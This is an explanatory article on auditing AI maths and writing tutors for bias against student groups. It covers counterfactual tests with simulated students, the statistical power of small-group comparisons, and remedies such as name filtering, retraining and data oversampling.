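Before release, the toolmaker uses invented students to run a counterfactual audit on the finished product. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because the product's own instructions can change the result.

In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested LiveHint AI, a maths tutor that the US company Carnegie Learning had launched in some school districts. They ran the tutor on different language models and varied the simulated students' messages by adding "I am Spanish", switching from American to Indian English, or including typos and slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch to another language. It was also more likely to simplify its wording and add explanations when a message contained typos or slang. Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering describes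 the work in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

The company's account gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much this would matter to a student. Simpler wording might even help students who type badly because they are struggling, but it would patronise those who are just typing on a phone.

Realistic test messages are harder to write than they seem. UPchieve originally planned to have language models rewrite its English transcripts in African American English and Mexican Spanglish, but the models produced ordinary Spanish and outdated stereotypes. People who speak a dialect should therefore write or check test messages in that dialect.

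*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which examined decisions by language models outside education, found that changing a prompt's wording or the position of items in it could change an audit's verdict. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with several versions of the prompt. The paper also warns against treating a result of "no difference" as proof of fairness.

Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about their own tutoring benchmark, partly because simulated students make different mistakes and ask for help differently from real ones. But they consider testing with simulated students an ethical requirement before a tutor reaches a classroom, because an experiment on real students could expose them to biased teaching. Companies can afford such a test, even if most schools can't. The partial test of GPT-5-mini took about 126,000 calls to the model and 101 million tokens, the small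 pieces of text that models process.

Next, the auditor compares real students from different groups whose work is equally good. This requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the tool, such as marks from teachers who don't know who wrote what.

Researchers at the testing organisation ETS did something similar in 2024, comparing GPT-4o's scores with human scores on more than 13,000 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, the model penalised Asian American students more than other groups. Such a comparison treats the human scores as correct, so if the human graders were too generous to one group, a fair model would look biased against that group.

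**Outcomes for real groups.** Once students have used the tutor for a term, the school can compare how much each group learned. Any gap may be due to differences in homes and teachers rather than the tutor. A better test is to assign students at random to two versions of the tutor and check whether changing versions helps one group less than another. Carnegie Learning has connected LiveHint AI to UpGrade, its platform for randomised trials, which could make this fairly easy. Students who opt out of the AI version wouldn't be a fair comparison group, because their families chose to opt out.

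### Why small groups are hard to test

Suppose a school has 25 English learners and measures their progress on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of students:

standard error = 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.39. If the tutor leaves these students 0.1 standard deviations behind, the school has almost no chance of detecting it. The table's figures are for a comparison group so large that its average adds no uncertainty.

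| Students in the group | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 785 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With 25 students, a true gap of 0.1 would give a statistically significant result only about 8% of the time. Those significant results would overstate the gap, because a measured gap must be at least 0.39 to count as significant, and about one in eleven of them would point the wrong way. UPchieve's audit had this problem. Its measure of scoring error averaged about 15% lower for students who were both Black and Hispanic or Latine than for White students, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

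Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the standard error for 25 students from 0.20 to 0.14 if those scores explain half of the variation in progress. Pooling data across schools helps more. About 32 schools with 25 English learners each could detect a gap of 0.1, provided the tutor works in much the same way in all of them. This is a good reason for districts or toolmakers, rather than single schools, to run the audit.

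Tests with invented students largely avoid the problem, because the auditor can submit each essay twice, changing only the student's label, and measure the difference. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 600 essays give a standard error of 0.02. The school with 25 English learners can therefore measure precisely how a label changes the tutor's comments, but it still can't measure precisely how much its own students learn.

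### Changing what the model receives

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore a student's identity, but the evidence that similar instructions work is poor. UPchieve's models strayed beyond maths despite an instruction not to. Jadhav and colleagues' models still marked essays down for informal wording, though the penalty might have been larger without the instruction. An instruction can also raise everyone's scores, as happened when Siedahmed and colleagues told GPT-4o not to penalise dialect.

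Replacing labels with needs and performance records is more promising. In the school-counselling experiment, detailed records shrank most gaps even though the label was still in the prompt. But a vague note such as "needs simple work" is no better than a label, and records can carry old bias. If a teacher marked a student down unfairly last year, the model receives that grade as a fact.

Schools can also filter out names. Route Fifty's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports on a test by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, in which AI tools wrote different behaviour plans depending on the student's name. MagicSchool, which tells teachers not to enter names, said it could not reproduce the result. A filter is more reliable than an instruction to teachers, but it can miss nicknames and unusual spellings, or delete "Juliet" from an essay on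 Shakespeare. It also leaves in dialect and other clues to the student's background.

Some decisions are better left to students. Carnegie Learning suggests letting them choose the tutor's language, so that the tutor doesn't switch to Spanish just because a student mentions Spain. This works for visible features such as language or text size, but not for criticism that the tutor leaves out, because students don't know there was a choice to make.

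### Changing the model

A toolmaker can replace a model that does badly in an audit. This is easier in LiveHint AI, which can use a different model for each part of the system. But a model that treats groups evenly in maths may not do so in physics, and its next version may behave differently, so each change requires another audit.

Further training can reduce a specific bias. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness and Explainability in LLM-Generated Support for Online Learning Discussion Forums*, trained GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA 3 to answer forum posts, using a collection of 29,604 posts from 11 Stanford online courses. In one version of the training, they added copies of the posts with the gender changed, so that the models would learn to reply in the same tone either way. They then compared how positive or negative the replies were across the original and altered posts.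 The extra training made the tone more even, but the replies still had problems with accuracy and comprehension.

Training can also reduce bias in one behavior while increasing it in another. TutorRL became more even in the tone of its physics corrections but less even in how often it addressed mistakes. An audit that checked only tone would have missed the increase in bias. The training rewarded good tutoring but not equal treatment, so rewarding both might work better.

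An older idea is to balance the training data without using demographics. *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (Cock, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict which students need help, using data from 191 undergraduates in a linear algebra course and 264 middle-schoolers playing a science game. When a type of student is rare in the training data, a model can do well overall but get those students wrong. Oversampling, a common fix, gives the model extra examples of the rare type.

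Cock and colleagues tried to reduce bias in two ways. One used combinations of attributes, such as girls from a wealthier district. The other used patterns of behaviour, such as studying regularly but falling behind the course schedule. Both reduced bias, and the behavioural version needed no demographic data for training. The researchers still needed that data to check that it had worked, so the original dilemma remains. The groups were also small, with only about 67 women in the algebra course, and the method may not work for a language model trained on billions of pages.

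### What a teacher can and can't catch

Toolmakers often rely on a teacher to review what the AI writes. In a 2025 trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, described by FutureEd, human tutors approved or edited each reply from LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, before students saw it. A reviewer can catch a wrong answer or an insulting comment, but biased feedback often looks reasonable. If a comment praises an essay and corrects two spellings, the reviewer can't tell from it that the same essay would have got advice on its argument if the student had a different label.

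Suppose a tool gives such advice in 60% of its comments to most students but only 45% of those to English learners. In a class with six English learners, that is about three comments with advice instead of four, a difference no teacher would notice. Detecting it reliably would require someone to count the advice in about 170 comments for each group.

The software could generate a second comment with the student's label or name removed and show the teacher both versions without identifying which is which. This would expose some differences in individual comments, but teachers would have more to read. For patterns across a whole class or district, the software could count how often each group got advice, praise or easier work, and the analyst with access to the audit store could send teachers a short report of the results each term.
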